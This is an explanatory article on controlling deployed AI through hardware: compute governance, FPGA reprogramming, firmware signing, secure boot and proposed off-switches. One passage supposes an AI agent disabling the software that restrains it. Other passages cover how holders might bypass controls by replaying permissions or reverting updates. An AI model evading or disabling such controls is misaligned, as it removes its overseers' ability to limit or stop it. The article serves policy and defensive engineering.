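# Can AI systems be controlled by changing their hardware after deployment?

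## What does it mean to change AI hardware after deployment?

Most current AI systems are neural networks, and the large ones run on accelerators, chips that do neural-network arithmetic quickly. Training sets a network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. In deployment, an operator loads the weights onto accelerators in a data centre or a device, and people begin to use the system. Changing AI hardware after deployment means altering those accelerators once they are in place, for instance by rewriting their circuits, replacing the low-level code that manages them, or triggering a switch that the maker built in.

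People may change an AI system's hardware after deployment to repair the system, lock it in its present state or stop it. What they can change depends a good deal on the type of chip. Engineers have been reconfiguring one type in the field since the 1980s, but the circuits in the chips that run most of today's AI cannot be altered after manufacture. It also depends on who can get an instruction onto the chip, because the hardware carries out a change in the same way whether it comes from a regulator, the manufacturer, the owner or a thief.

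### Why chips attract regulators

The idea of controlling AI through its hardware comes from work on compute governance, which treats computing power ("compute") as a lever for policy. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) makes the case at greatest length. It compares chips with the other things a developer needs, which are data, algorithms and skilled people, and with the trained model that results, and finds chips the easiest to govern. Chips are detectable because the largest systems need thousands of them, usually in one place with a large power supply. They are excludable because whoever has a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same hour of its time. They are quantifiable because an inspector can count them and look up how many operations each performs per second. Very few companies can make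 them, and when the paper came out, a single firm, TSMC of Taiwan, produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. A trained model scores low on detectability and quantifiability because it is a file, and once it is public anyone can copy it at almost no cost.

Sastry and colleagues also point out that a single copy of a model needs fairly little compute, so an authority would struggle to find out which computers are running it. They advise governments to leave small-scale computing and non-AI computing alone.

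Detectability and the rest are reasons for controlling who gets a chip, but they do not show that anyone can change the chip afterwards. In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) criticizes policy papers for invoking "hardware kill switches" and similar devices without asking whether engineers can build them, at what cost and against which attackers. He rated the feasibility of 20 proposed mechanisms. Most of those ready for use today monitor chips or rely on administrative acts, such as export controls or suspending a cloud customer's account. On-chip meters and off-switches, which would act on the hardware itself, still need research and development.

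### The kinds of chip

*Why AI Chips Matter*, an issue brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), lists three types of AI chips: GPUs, FPGAs and certain ASICs.

A GPU (graphics processing unit) was originally a chip for drawing images. It has many arithmetic units that work in parallel, which also suits neural networks, and it runs whatever program the user loads. An ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit) is less general. Its designers lay out the circuits for one kind of task, such as multiplying the large tables of numbers that make up a neural network, so it does that task with less waste. Both are fixed-circuit chips, which means their circuits stay as the factory made them, even when a user loads a new program onto a GPU.

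An FPGA (field-programmable gate array) forms its circuits from small lookup tables, which each store the outputs of one simple logical function, and from wires that programmable switches connect or separate. A table with two inputs has four entries, one for each combination of 0 and 1. In an example from the textbook *Parallel Programming for FPGAs* (2018), the table acts as an AND gate when the entry for "both inputs are 1" holds a 1 and the other three hold a 0. Changing the two entries for unequal inputs to 1 turns the same silicon into an OR gate. A configuration file called the bitstream sets all the entries and switches, and a modern chip has millions of them. Boutros and Betz (2023), in *Field-Programmable Gate Array Architecture*, note that an operator can add features or fix bugs in an installed FPGA by loading a new bitstream, which is why it is called "field-programmable". The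 same circuit takes up more room and runs more slowly on an FPGA than on an ASIC (application-specific integrated circuit), whose circuits are fixed at manufacture.

*Beyond the GPU* (Urías Jiménez, 2025), a short overview that favours FPGAs, calls the architecture of ordinary processors and GPUs "immutable". That is true of the circuits, but a GPU's programs, the weights it reads and some of its low-level code can all be replaced.

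Hardwired-model chips, a newer fixed-circuit design, are at the opposite extreme from the FPGA because each chip has the weights of one model built into its structure. The Canadian start-up Taalas produced the first well-known one, the HC1. According to heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon*, it can run only Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model from Meta. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026), a Russian news report on the chipmaker AMD's purchase of Taalas, says that no software update can swap the built-in model, so running a different model requires a different chip.

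### Keys and signatures

A chip that accepts changes from outside needs a way to distinguish approved changes from forged ones. Digital signatures are the usual method, and nearly every mechanism for controlling installed hardware relies on them.

The approving party, say a chipmaker, generates two linked numbers, a private key and a public key. It keeps the private key secret and puts a copy of the public key, which it can share with anyone, in the chip. To approve a file, the chipmaker's computer calculates a short fingerprint of the file and combines it with the private key to produce a signature, which is sent with the file. The chip then calculates the fingerprint of the file it received and uses the public key to check whether the signature matches. If anyone changed even one bit of the file on the way, the signature does not match and the chip does not load the file.

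The public key can check signatures but cannot produce them, so an attacker who takes a chip apart and reads the key still cannot forge a signature. An attacker who replaced the key with their own could take control of the chip, so makers put the key where nobody can overwrite it. Ansari reports that Nvidia's H100, a data-centre GPU, has keys fused onto the chip at the factory and a start-up procedure called secure boot, which verifies the signature on the firmware, the low-level software that starts and manages the chip. He also describes a proposed off-switch that keeps the public key in read-only memory written during manufacture. The off-switch's checking circuit is small, with about 9,000 logic gates on chips that have tens of billions of transistors.

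A chip that holds its own private key can also sign a report about the firmware it is running, and a distant party can check that report. Engineers call this remote attestation.

A valid signature does not show that a message is new. Suppose a regulator sends a chip a signed permission to run for another month. The owner could record the message and replay it every month indefinitely. The standard remedy is for the chip to generate a fresh random number, known as a nonce, and accept only a permission that includes it. A weakness in the circuits themselves is harder to fix. If cryptographers find a way to break the signature scheme built into a chip's hardware, Ansari notes, the remedy is new hardware.

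A signature shows only that someone with the private key approved the file, not that the file is safe or that this person should have the key. The practical ability to load a new configuration or new firmware is called write access, and whoever holds the keys has it. A government may have the legal right to order a change to a chip but be unable to make the change itself, if a company in another country holds the key.

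### What a hardware change can reach

A running AI system has several layers, and a change to one may leave the others exactly as they were.

| Layer | What it consists of | What a hardware change can do to it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The learned numbers, normally in memory beside the processor | On a GPU, nothing directly. On a hardwired-model chip the weights are part of the circuits |
| Software | Programs that load the weights, run the model and filter what goes in and out | Nothing directly, though the hardware can slow a program or stop it |
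| Firmware | Low-level code that starts and manages the chip | New firmware can replace it, normally only with the right signature |
| Arithmetic circuits | Multipliers, adders and the paths between them | A new bitstream can redraw them on an FPGA. On GPUs and ASICs they stay as made |
| Guard logic | Circuits or firmware that check, limit or block what the accelerator does | It can cut the chip's speed or halt it, if the designers included it |

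Firmware is technically software, but it belongs with the hardware here because the chipmaker usually writes it and the chip does not start without it.

A very small example shows why the line between weights and circuits matters so much. The unit of a neural network is the neuron. In the standard description, which Giasemis (2025), in *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures*, also uses, a neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through an activation function. With two inputs this is

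y = g(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b)

A common choice of g turns any negative sum into zero and leaves a positive one unchanged. If the bias is 0, the weights are 0.7 and −0.5, and the inputs are 3 and 4, the sum is 2.1 − 2.0 = 0.1, so the neuron passes a weak signal of 0.1 to the next layer.

Suppose an engineer replaced the multipliers with ones that were twice as fast and used half the energy. The new circuit would still read 0.7 and 3 from memory and return 2.1, so the neuron's output would still be 0.1. If someone instead left the circuits alone and changed the first weight in the file to 0.6, the sum would be 1.8 − 2.0 = −0.2 and the neuron would output zero. A large model has billions of such numbers, and they determine its behaviour on a GPU.

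The circuits matter only if they do different arithmetic. Suppose the new multiplier accepts only weights that are multiples of 0.5. It has to round 0.7 down to 0.5, so the sum becomes 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, and the neuron is again silent. Real products also use coarse rounding. Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI*, which announced the Taalas chip, acknowledges that using a mixture of 3-bit numbers, which have only eight possible values, and 6-bit numbers somewhat reduced the model's quality compared with the same model on GPUs. But coarse rounding is a poor way to control a model because it degrades everything the model does. Nobody could choose a rounding rule that removed, say, a model's willingness to help with a cyberattack and left its arithmetic and its French intact.

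Rewriting a circuit can deliberately change a model's answers only where the circuit contains the model, as in a hardwired-model chip or an FPGA design that builds the weights into the logic. In other systems, the hardware controls whether the computation runs, how fast, and with whose permission. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026), a paper on regulating freely downloadable models, makes the same division, using hardware checks for the machinery of computation and software safeguards for what the model does.

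Guard logic that cannot alter a model's weights might still give limited control over which weights run, by comparing their fingerprint with a signed list and halting the chip if there is no match. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across an accelerator, and mentions this kind of licence for particular weights as future work.

One reason to build controls into hardware is that software can easily change a model's weights, and therefore its behaviour, and the wrong party can use that same access. In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, a simulation study from Princeton University, Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026) consider an AI agent with broad access to the computer on which it runs. Such an agent can edit configuration files and may be able to disable the programs that restrain it. They therefore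 put the restraint in circuits that no software interface exposes, and use it to limit the model's capability, meaning the quality and speed of its output. With less hardware available, the operator or the agent must accept slower answers or switch to a weaker model. Their security argument assumes that neither the model nor a human attacker can alter the circuits on the chip. Reprogrammable hardware weakens that assumption. If an authority can rewrite the guard circuits after deployment, safety depends on nobody else having the key needed to do so.

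### Patch, freeze and shut down

Patching a deployed system means changing it to remove a fault or an unwanted behaviour. Turning the system off is not a patch, because the fault returns when the power does. An ordinary software update replaces files such as weights, filters or drivers, and for a model on a GPU this is usually the only way to change the model's outputs. A hardware patch changes a different layer, by installing a new bitstream on an FPGA or new firmware on a GPU. It is suited to fixing faults in that layer, such as a multiplier that gives wrong results for certain inputs or a hole in the start-up check.

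To freeze a deployed model, circuit or limit is to make it unalterable. A software update doesn't do this, because it leaves the system open to further updates. Nor is it enough for an operator to stop updating, since they can start again later. A freeze needs an obstacle that remains even if the operator changes their mind, such as a fuse, which in chip design means an on-chip bit that the chip can write once and never reset. Most FPGAs, according to Boutros and Betz, keep their configuration in SRAM, a type of memory that loses its contents without power. A power cut therefore wipes the circuits, and at the next start the chip loads a bitstream again from a source its designers chose. Freezing such an FPGA requires freezing that source too, or at least the rule about which bitstreams the chip accepts.

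Shutting a chip down means stopping it from doing useful computation, temporarily or permanently. A software command can end a program, but the operator can launch it again a minute later. Cutting the power is more thorough and needs no new technology. Sastry and colleagues note that whoever possesses a chip can exclude others simply by disconnecting it from the network or the electricity supply. But a regulator in another country, or a manufacturer that sold the chip two years ago, does not possess it and so cannot disconnect it. Shutdown mechanisms inside the chip are meant for cases in which whoever possesses it wants to keep the system running. The best-known proposal is a dead-man's switch, which stops the chip unless it keeps receiving permission, so the authority only has to withhold the next permission. For chips without a constant network connection, the permission can take the form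 of an offline licence, a signed file that allows the chip a limited amount of work or time.

Stopping a chip does not stop a model if copies of its weights exist elsewhere, because the model can still run unchanged on other machines. Shutting down every chip that could run a small model is hopeless, but it is at least conceivable to shut down the clusters that can run the largest models at full speed.

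### Five tests of a control point

A control point is a place where an authorised party can change or stop a system and others cannot readily prevent or reverse it. Whether some mechanism deserves the name comes down to five tests:

- It reaches the behaviour in question.
- It takes effect in time.
- Only the authorised party can use it.
- The holder of the chip cannot readily reverse it.
- It spares other uses.

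Unplugging the machine does well on the first two tests and badly on the rest. It immediately stops everything the machine does, but anyone in the building can do it, the holder can undo it in a second, and it halts the hospital's records along with the chatbot. A routine software update can reach the weights, arrive within minutes and leave other programs alone, but the holder may decline it or restore the previous files. The case for hardware changes depends on their working better than either method against an unwilling holder, without doing much worse on the other tests.

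Reach is hard to achieve on fixed-circuit accelerators, for the reason the two-weight neuron example illustrates. A mechanism on a GPU may be fast, exclusive and irreversible yet still have no effect on a model's outputs.

A signed command may take effect in a fraction of a second, but only if the chip already contains the circuit that responds to it. A control built only into new chips is therefore of little help in an emergency involving older ones. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* estimates that designing and manufacturing new hardware will take years, and that replacing existing accelerators will take longer still. *The Open-Weight Paradox* also predicts that older chips will stay in use for years with few or no guarantees.

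Exclusivity depends on keeping the keys from other parties, which now include the AI system itself. On reversal, the word "readily" matters because an attacker with a good laboratory and physical possession of the chip can defeat many protections. Ansari thinks an absolutely tamper-proof chip is the wrong standard. He would settle for tamper-evident hardware, which lets an inspector see that someone has interfered, much as nuclear inspectors' seals do. That standard is sensible for a treaty with regular inspections, but less reassuring where the harm could be over before the inspector arrives.

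A full shutdown most clearly fails the last test, that other uses should continue undisturbed. Ma and colleagues classify it as an all-or-nothing measure that disrupts every other job on the chip and has a single point of failure. Two of their design criteria, a quick response and little effect on the rest of the chip, are close to two of the five tests. They also ask for low cost, which the mechanism needs to be adopted but not to work.

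The tests can conflict. If no one can ever lift a limit, the holder can't remove it, but the authority can't correct a mistake in it either. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that engineers can repair some flaws in the firmware of an accelerator's security features, but usually can't repair a hardware flaw after manufacture, and that replacing defective chips could involve millions of expensive units. A chip that the authority can correct after installation avoids the cost of replacement, but the holder might exploit the mechanism that allows the correction. FPGAs have had such a mechanism from the beginning.

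## How is an FPGA reprogrammed in the field, and what can that repair?

Most FPGAs lose their circuits when the power goes off, so they load a configuration file, called a bitstream, each time they start. According to AMD's *UltraScale Architecture Configuration* (2023), the manual for one large family of FPGAs, users can reprogram the chips in place an unlimited number of times. A field update loads a different bitstream through the same ports as a normal start.

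Loading the file usually takes seconds or less. Producing it takes much longer, and that is where a repair begins.

### From a revised design to a bitstream

Suppose a factory camera uses an FPGA to run a small neural network that looks for cracked bottles, and one adder in the circuit is too narrow. The adder keeps a running sum in 16 bits, which can hold whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. If the sum is 32,760 and the next product is 10, the result is too large and wraps round to −32,766, so a strong sign of a crack becomes a strong sign that the bottle is sound. Engineers could keep the sums small by shrinking all the weights, which would lose some precision, or, because the circuit is on an FPGA, they could widen the adder.

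The engineers start from the circuit's source code. *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions* (Antunes and Podobas, 2026) describes two ways to write it. An engineer can use a hardware description language such as Verilog and specify which data move between which registers. Or the engineer can write a program in C and have a high-level synthesis tool turn it into a circuit. This second method is easier to learn but leaves many decisions to the tool. Widening the adder may mean changing a single line. The engineers would normally simulate the new circuit on an ordinary computer first, using the inputs that exposed the fault.

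The next step, synthesis, translates the text into a list of components that the chip has, such as lookup tables and one-bit registers, and the connections between them. Placement software then assigns each component to a position on the chip, and routing software chooses the wires and switches that connect the components. Both are hard search problems, because a large chip has millions of positions and moving one component closer to a neighbour takes it further from others.

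The result has to pass a timing check. If the circuit runs at 200 MHz, its clock ticks every 5 nanoseconds, and each signal must get from one register through the logic to the next within that time. A wider adder takes longer to carry digits, so a path that took 4.8 nanoseconds before might now take 5.4. The engineers can try another placement, spread the addition over two ticks, or slow the clock to 185 MHz. They can't ignore the failure, because a circuit that is slightly too slow may work when the chip is cool but give wrong sums when it warms up.

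The software writes the bitstream only after that. In AMD's UltraScale+ chips, the bitstream consists of thousands of frames, each with 93 words of 32 bits. Its length is fixed for a given chip and settings, whatever the design, so the repaired file is as long as the faulty one unless the engineers compress it.

For a large design, the steps from synthesis to bitstream commonly take hours, and a failed timing check can force engineers to start again. Even Urías Jiménez, who favours FPGAs, calls reprogramming them laborious and time-consuming. An authority that wanted to change a circuit within seconds would therefore need a bitstream compiled in advance for a foreseen fault or emergency.

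### Signing, delivery and loading

AMD's chips can check a bitstream's RSA digital signature and can decrypt a bitstream that was encrypted to stop competitors from copying the design. The chip stores the decryption key in a small battery-powered memory or in fuses. Both protections are optional, and a chip with them turned off will load any well-formed file for its model. The company that builds the finished product normally makes that choice and sets the keys, so the camera company in the example, rather than AMD, would usually control write access to the FPGA at first. Researchers have defeated the protection on some chips.

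Updating ten thousand cameras in other people's factories requires a delivery system. *FPGA Lifecycle Management for RISC-V Systems*, which Liu and Hunt presented at a conference in June 2026, describes one. Engineers package the bitstream with the software that depends on it and upload the package to a central store, where automated tests check it before approval. Each device has an ordinary processor running Linux next to the FPGA. The processor fetches the approved package over an encrypted connection on which both ends prove their identity, makes sure the necessary drivers are present, and writes the bitstream to the FPGA while the rest of the device keeps running. If the new version fails its checks, the processor restores the previous one.

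Liu and Hunt built a prototype of this on a single chip that combines two Arm processors with FPGA circuitry, and used it to swap between versions of a matrix-multiplication circuit. The design can't force an unwilling owner to take part. Whoever administers the Linux system can stop it from fetching packages, and can load a different bitstream onto the FPGA unless the FPGA itself checks signatures.

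An FPGA can receive its configuration file, the bitstream, in two ways. In what AMD calls master mode, the chip itself reads the bitstream from flash memory on the same board. In slave mode, an outside processor sends it the bitstream, which may come from a hard disk or over a network. Most chips also have a test port, JTAG, that technicians can use with a cable in either mode. A repair will be lost at the next power cut unless it also changes the flash or other source the chip loads from.

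An interrupted or damaged update could leave a remote device useless, so designers keep a known good image in reserve. AMD's *IPROG Embedded in the Bitstream* (2025) describes the usual arrangement. The safe image is stored at the start of the flash memory and the new one further along. Engineers edit a jump command in the safe image so that the chip goes directly to the new one. If the new image fails to load, the chip returns to the original. The engineering blog *MicroZed Chronicles* demonstrates this with two images that print different greetings to show which one loaded. On AMD's newer Versal chips, the chip also searches for the next good image after a failed signature check, if the designers enabled that check, according to AMD's *Fallback Boot and MultiBoot*.

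Fallback protects against bad files more than bad designs. If the engineers made a new mistake while widening the adder, the bitstream would still arrive intact, carry a valid signature and load normally. Many designs add a watchdog, a timer that resets the chip unless the running circuit keeps signalling it. That catches a circuit that has frozen, but not one that still runs and gives wrong answers. Fallback also brings back the old fault, because the safe image still has the 16-bit adder. An owner who preferred the old behaviour might be able to restore it just by damaging the new file, unless the engineers had replaced the safe image too.

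### How long loading takes

The time to load a bitstream is roughly

t = S / (w × f)

where S is the size of the bitstream in bits, w is the width of the port, meaning how many bits enter at once, and f is how many times per second the port accepts them. A file of 100 megabytes has 800 million bits. A 32-bit port at 100 MHz takes in 32 × 100 million = 3.2 billion bits per second, so the load takes 800 million ÷ 3.2 billion = 0.25 seconds.

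AMD publishes the maximum speed of each port, and its manual gives the bitstream length of each chip. Putting the two together gives these times for a small FPGA and two very large ones:

| Chip | Bitstream, million bits | 32-bit port at 125 MHz | 4-bit flash port at 125 MHz | JTAG cable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AU7P | 25 | 0.006 s | 0.05 s | 0.4 s |
| VU13P | 907 | 0.23 s | 1.8 s | 45 s |
| VU19P | 1,593 | 0.40 s | 3.2 s | 80 s |

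JTAG accepts one bit at a time, and its clock is slower on the two large chips, each made of several pieces of silicon in one package.

These are best cases because they leave out the delay at power-on, the time to fetch the file and whatever the rest of the system does while it restarts. *Fast SEU Detection and Recovery in FPGA-Based AI Accelerators* (Cora, Vacca and colleagues, 2026) reports that a full reconfiguration of a KCU105 development board takes 13 seconds. The board's chip has a bitstream of 128 million bits, which should take 0.03 seconds to load through a fast port and under 3 seconds through JTAG, according to the formula. Most of the 13 seconds presumably goes on the other steps. The total is still very short compared with the compilation time.

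### Changing part of a chip

A full reconfiguration stops everything on the FPGA. Partial reconfiguration rewrites one region while the rest keeps running. AMD now sells this as Dynamic Function eXchange. Altera, another FPGA maker, offers the same ability, and its *Quartus® Prime Pro Edition User Guide* (2026) calls the alternative circuits for a region "personas".

The designers have to plan for it by dividing the chip into a static part, which doesn't change, and one or more reconfigurable regions with fixed borders. In the bottle camera, the static part might hold the connection to the camera and the network, and a separate region might hold the neural-network circuits. To replace those circuits, a controller, which can be an outside processor or a circuit in the static part, fetches a partial bitstream from memory. Gates along the border then disconnect the region, because its outputs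 can be random while its circuits change, and a stray signal could write bad data to memory. The controller sends the partial bitstream to a configuration port. AMD's *Configuration Modes* explains that the file includes the addresses of the frames it changes, so a valid one cannot end up in the wrong part of the chip. After the last frame is loaded, the region resets and the gates reconnect it.

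Loading is faster because the file is smaller. A region with a tenth of the frames takes about a tenth of the time.

A partial update has to fit the static design exactly, because every wire that crosses the border between them must connect on both sides. According to *How to Use Dynamic Function eXchange (Partial Reconfiguration)*, a guide from the American physics laboratory SLAC, engineers must build the static design, including its routing, before they build the part that goes into the region. This limits what an outsider could do with write access. A regulator that held the signing key for the bottle camera without the company's design files could load an empty circuit or commission an entirely new one, but it could not make a small change to the existing circuit, such as widening one adder.

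A bitstream cannot change some parts of an FPGA, the most important being the circuits that receive and check bitstreams. On recent chips, AMD's *Design Criteria* (2022) lets engineers put nearly everything else in a reconfigurable region, including clocks and high-speed links, but requires the configuration components to remain in the static part. These include the ICAP, the internal port through which a partial bitstream often arrives. Even a full bitstream changes only how a design uses such components, so no update can correct a flaw built into the circuit that checks signatures.

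*Design Criteria* also lists the DSP blocks as reconfigurable. DSP blocks are ready-made multipliers and adders, which designers include because the same arithmetic built from lookup tables takes more room and runs more slowly. A bitstream sets what a block multiplies and whether it adds the result to a running sum, but it cannot change the multiplier's circuitry. Engineers who found a defective block would have to move its work to another block or build a replacement from lookup tables.

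A new bitstream also can't change ready-made processors on the chip, like the two Arm processors in Liu and Hunt's prototype. *Adaptive Computing in Robotics* (Mayoral-Vilches and Corradi, 2021), a white paper from the FPGA maker Xilinx (now part of AMD), claims that reconfiguration can patch flaws in a chip's hardware architecture. Its examples are Meltdown and Spectre, two flaws in ordinary processors that let a program read data belonging to others. An engineer could correct such a flaw with a new bitstream if the processor were built out of lookup tables, but not if it were a ready-made Arm processor on the same chip.

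### Weights in memory and weights in the circuit

A new bitstream can change a network's answers only if the circuit contains the weights. Of the two main ways of running a network on an FPGA, only one puts the weights in the circuit.

In an overlay, the bitstream turns the FPGA into a programmable processor for neural networks, and the weights are data that the processor reads. Antunes and Podobas call these designs time-multiplexed, because one set of multipliers computes each layer of the network in turn. In TinyTPU, an open-source design that Cora and colleagues used, the circuit contains little information about the model. An ordinary processor writes the weights into one buffer and the inputs into another, places instructions in a queue, and collects the answers. Writing different weights into the first buffer changes the answers, as on a GPU.

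A dataflow design gives each layer of the network its own circuits, and data streams through them in turn. Tools such as FINN and hls4ml convert a trained network into such a design. Designers can keep the weights in memory that the owner can rewrite, or compile them into the logic as constants.

The two-input neuron from the first section, with weights 0.7 and −0.5 and inputs 3 and 4, is an example. Multiplying by −0.5 needs no multiplier, because halving a binary number only means connecting each wire one place further down, and a little extra logic reverses the sign. If the tool rounds 0.7 to 0.75, which is a half plus a quarter, that multiplication needs only two sets of shifted wires and an adder. The neuron computes 2.25 − 2.0 = 0.25 and passes on a weak signal. If the engineers then retrain the network and the first weight becomes 0.5, the circuit no longer needs the quarter or the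 adder that joined it to the half. The sum becomes 1.5 − 2.0 = −0.5, and the neuron passes on no signal. Because the device has no file of weights to edit, the engineers must install the new weight by compiling and loading a new bitstream, which is in effect a new model.

If the weights are part of the bitstream and the chip checks signatures, the bitstream's signature also covers the weights. An owner would have to get past the same check to tamper with the model as to tamper with the circuit. In an overlay, the weights may not have this protection.

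Llama 3.1 8B, the small language model that Taalas built into its chip, has too many weights to fit in a single bitstream. It has roughly 8 billion weights, while the largest bitstream in AMD's manual, for the VU19P, has about 1.6 billion bits. At 4 bits each, the weights come to 32 billion bits, twenty times the entire bitstream, which must also configure the circuits that use them. Even at one bit per weight, they would fill five such bitstreams. Networks that fit into the logic of one FPGA are far smaller, such as those that classify images or monitor a sensor. A language model on FPGAs would ordinarily keep its weights in memory, so a new bitstream would not change them.

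### Repairs in the field and in the laboratory

Field reconfiguration is useful in spacecraft because nobody can go out and replace the chip. Antunes and Podobas give this as one reason FPGAs have become central to spacecraft computing. An ASIC would use less power, but its functions can't change after launch.

NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in February 2021, has a radiation-hardened FPGA, the Virtex-5QV, in its vision computer. The computer helped guide the rover during its descent. An article in Semiconductor Engineering reports that NASA engineers on Earth then programmed the FPGA for computer-vision tasks. AMD, which now owns the product line, says the chip speeds up tasks such as filtering images and matching features between them. However, there is little evidence that the circuits themselves changed. I-Connect007's *NASA’s Self-Driving Perseverance Mars Rover 'Takes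 the Wheel'* describes the computer's move from landing to driving without mentioning new circuits, and new software could account for much of such a move. If the engineers did load a new bitstream, they gave a working chip a second job rather than correcting a fault.

Microsoft used FPGAs on a large scale in its data centres. Its Project Brainwave, announced in 2017, loaded them with an overlay, a processor for neural networks that users could run models on without designing any hardware. According to Urías Jiménez, it cut the delay by more than a factor of ten compared with ordinary processors in tests on the Bing search engine. The operator can improve such an overlay after installation, for instance by adding an operation that a new type of network needs. But users could run a new model on Brainwave without a redesign of the circuit, so it is not an example of correcting a model by changing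 circuits. In 2023 Microsoft announced its own AI accelerator, the Maia 100, which has fixed circuits.

The clearest evidence of repair comes from a laboratory study by Cora and colleagues of errors caused by radiation. A particle that strikes an FPGA can flip a bit in the memory that holds its configuration. On a fixed-circuit chip, a flipped bit corrupts some data, but on an FPGA it may alter a logic gate or disconnect a wire, and the circuit stays wrong until someone rewrites that part of the configuration. Operators can guard against this by scrubbing, which means regularly reading and rewriting the configuration. Scrubbing can take several milliseconds or longer to find an error, and a neural network may have produced many wrong results by then.

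Cora and colleagues made the accelerator test itself while in use. Its multipliers form a grid, and each column adds up its products. In test mode, the accelerator first multiplies every weight in a column by 1, so the column returns the sum of its weights. It then multiplies every weight by −1 and subtracts 1 from the total. If the weights are 3, −1 and 4, the two results should be 6 and −7. The accelerator checks these results against a sum that separate adders computed as the weights entered the grid.

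Suppose a particle has turned the 4 into a 5. The results are 7 and −8. They do not match the expected sum, but they still add up to −1, as the two results should. The circuit is therefore working and a weight is wrong, so reloading the weights fixes the error. If the results are 6 and −9, they add up to −3, and the fault must be in the circuit. The accelerator then alerts a small processor on the same chip, which loads a fresh copy of the accelerator's region by partial reconfiguration and resumes from the last correct step. If two attempts fail, the processor reloads the whole board.

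The test adds three clock cycles to each matrix multiplication. Cora and colleagues tried the system on two boards, deliberately flipping 20,000 bits in the configuration memory in separate trials. Partial reconfiguration made recovery up to 900 times faster on one board and up to 1,400 times faster on the other. If the baseline for the first board is the 13-second reload, its fastest recovery took about 14 milliseconds.

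The accelerator could repair itself without human help because it had a correct copy to return to. Every test in the system checks whether the weights and circuits are the ones the engineers loaded. A language model that helps with a cyberattack would pass, because its weights are intact and its multipliers work, and reloading the circuits would not change its behaviour. Repairing the faulty adder in the bottle camera is different, because the engineers know the correct sum and can design a circuit that produces it. Nobody can specify in that way what a language model should answer to every request, and the usual way to change its answers is to train it further, which produces new weights. On an overlay, the operator can install the new weights by writing them to memory.

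## What can still be changed on a chip with fixed circuits?

Many of a GPU's circuits read instructions or settings from memory, and people can rewrite that memory for as long as the chip is in use. Engineers cannot widen an adder on a GPU, which was possible on the FPGA in the bottle camera.

There are four main ways to change how a chip with fixed circuits behaves. An operator can replace its firmware, which runs on small control processors inside the chip. Microcode, the internal steps that an ordinary processor follows for its more complicated instructions, can also be updated. Changing the value in a configuration register, a small piece of memory, selects one of several behaviours that the designers built in. Some chips also leave the factory with working circuits switched off, and a signed permission from the maker can turn them on.

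| Means | What it can change | Who can make the change | After a restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware stored on the board | How the chip starts and works with the rest of the server | The maker signs it, the operator installs it | It stays |
| Firmware sent by the driver | How the GPU's control processor manages the chip | The maker signs it, whoever runs the server supplies it | The driver sends it again |
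| Microcode | The steps of certain processor instructions | The maker signs it, the server's start-up firmware or operating system loads it | The server loads it again |
| Configuration registers | Which built-in behaviour the chip uses | Usually whoever administers the server | Some settings stay, others return to their defaults |
| Licensed features | Whether a built-in circuit is on | The maker issues the permission, the owner installs it | It stays |

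### Installing firmware on an AI server

Nvidia's DGX H100 is a server with eight H100 GPUs. To update its firmware, an operator downloads a package from Nvidia's support site and installs it from the server's operating system or over the network. Nvidia's *About Firmware Updates* describes the network route, which goes through the baseboard management controller, a small separate computer for remote maintenance. The operator needs the controller's address, a user name and a password.

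One command updates all the firmware on the tray that holds the GPUs. According to Nvidia's *Firmware Update Steps*, this includes the GPUs' start-up firmware and the firmware for an FPGA and the switches that connect the GPUs. The new firmware takes effect after a restart, which the operator can order remotely for most of the tray. For certain security chips, it takes effect only after someone unplugs all the power supplies or a remotely controlled power unit cuts the electricity.

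Firmware updates can fix faults without changing a GPU's circuits. Nvidia's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix* warns that with firmware version 1.6.0 on these GPU trays, a GPU could lose its connection to the server during start-up if the operator had turned on a mode that encrypts traffic to the GPUs. It advises customers to use version 1.7.0 instead.

A server's operator cannot write new versions of this GPU firmware, because the chip accepts only files with Nvidia's signature. Nvidia can write them, but the published procedure gives it no way to install them without the operator's consent. A government that ordered a firmware change would need Nvidia to sign the file and the operator to install it.

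### Secure boot, step by step

A data-centre GPU checks its firmware each time it starts. On Hopper and Blackwell, the generations that Nvidia announced in 2022 and 2024, the check begins in a security processor called the FSP (Foundation Security Processor). The Linux kernel documentation's *FSP (Foundation Security Processor) and Secure Boot* gives the order of events:

1. When the power comes on, the FSP starts by itself from a read-only memory inside the GPU, the boot ROM, and completes its own secure boot. The server's main processor plays no part in this.
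2. The driver, the program on the server that operates the GPU, waits until the FSP is ready. It then sends the FSP a message with the location of a loading program called the FMC. The message also contains the program's fingerprint, a signature and a public key.
3. The FSP checks the signature against the fingerprint and the key. If they match, it starts the FMC.
4. The FMC checks and starts the main firmware on another control processor, the GSP (GPU System Processor), which sets up the GPU and manages its resources.
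5. The FSP reports success or an error to the driver.

Some servers add a check before these. A contributor answering the question *Are the On-Die Root of Trust and SEC2 security microcontroller physically the same thing?* on Nvidia's developer forum explains that a separate security chip outside the GPU checks the FSP's firmware and loads it, and the FSP's boot ROM then checks the firmware again.

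The public key arrives with the file, so the chip must also check that the key is Nvidia's, normally by comparing it with something the factory stored on the chip. The Linux account leaves out this step, but Nvidia's white paper *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) confirms that the GPU runs only firmware that Nvidia has signed. It adds that the hardware prevents any change to the loaded firmware until the next reset.

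If the FMC fails its check, the FSP does not start it, and the driver gets an error. The GSP then has no firmware, so the driver cannot initialise the GPU. A user's complaint on the same forum, *RTX 5090 FE*, shows roughly what the owner would see. The FSP on the user's consumer graphics card never finished starting. The computer still detected the card, but the driver could not initialise it. The cause is unknown, and a defect seems at least as likely as a bad signature.

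The server has its own secure boot, which can fail separately. Nertney and Mandakolathur explain that the server won't finish starting up if the program that loads the operating system is unsigned or its certificate has been revoked. If a driver fails its check, the server may still start without that driver.

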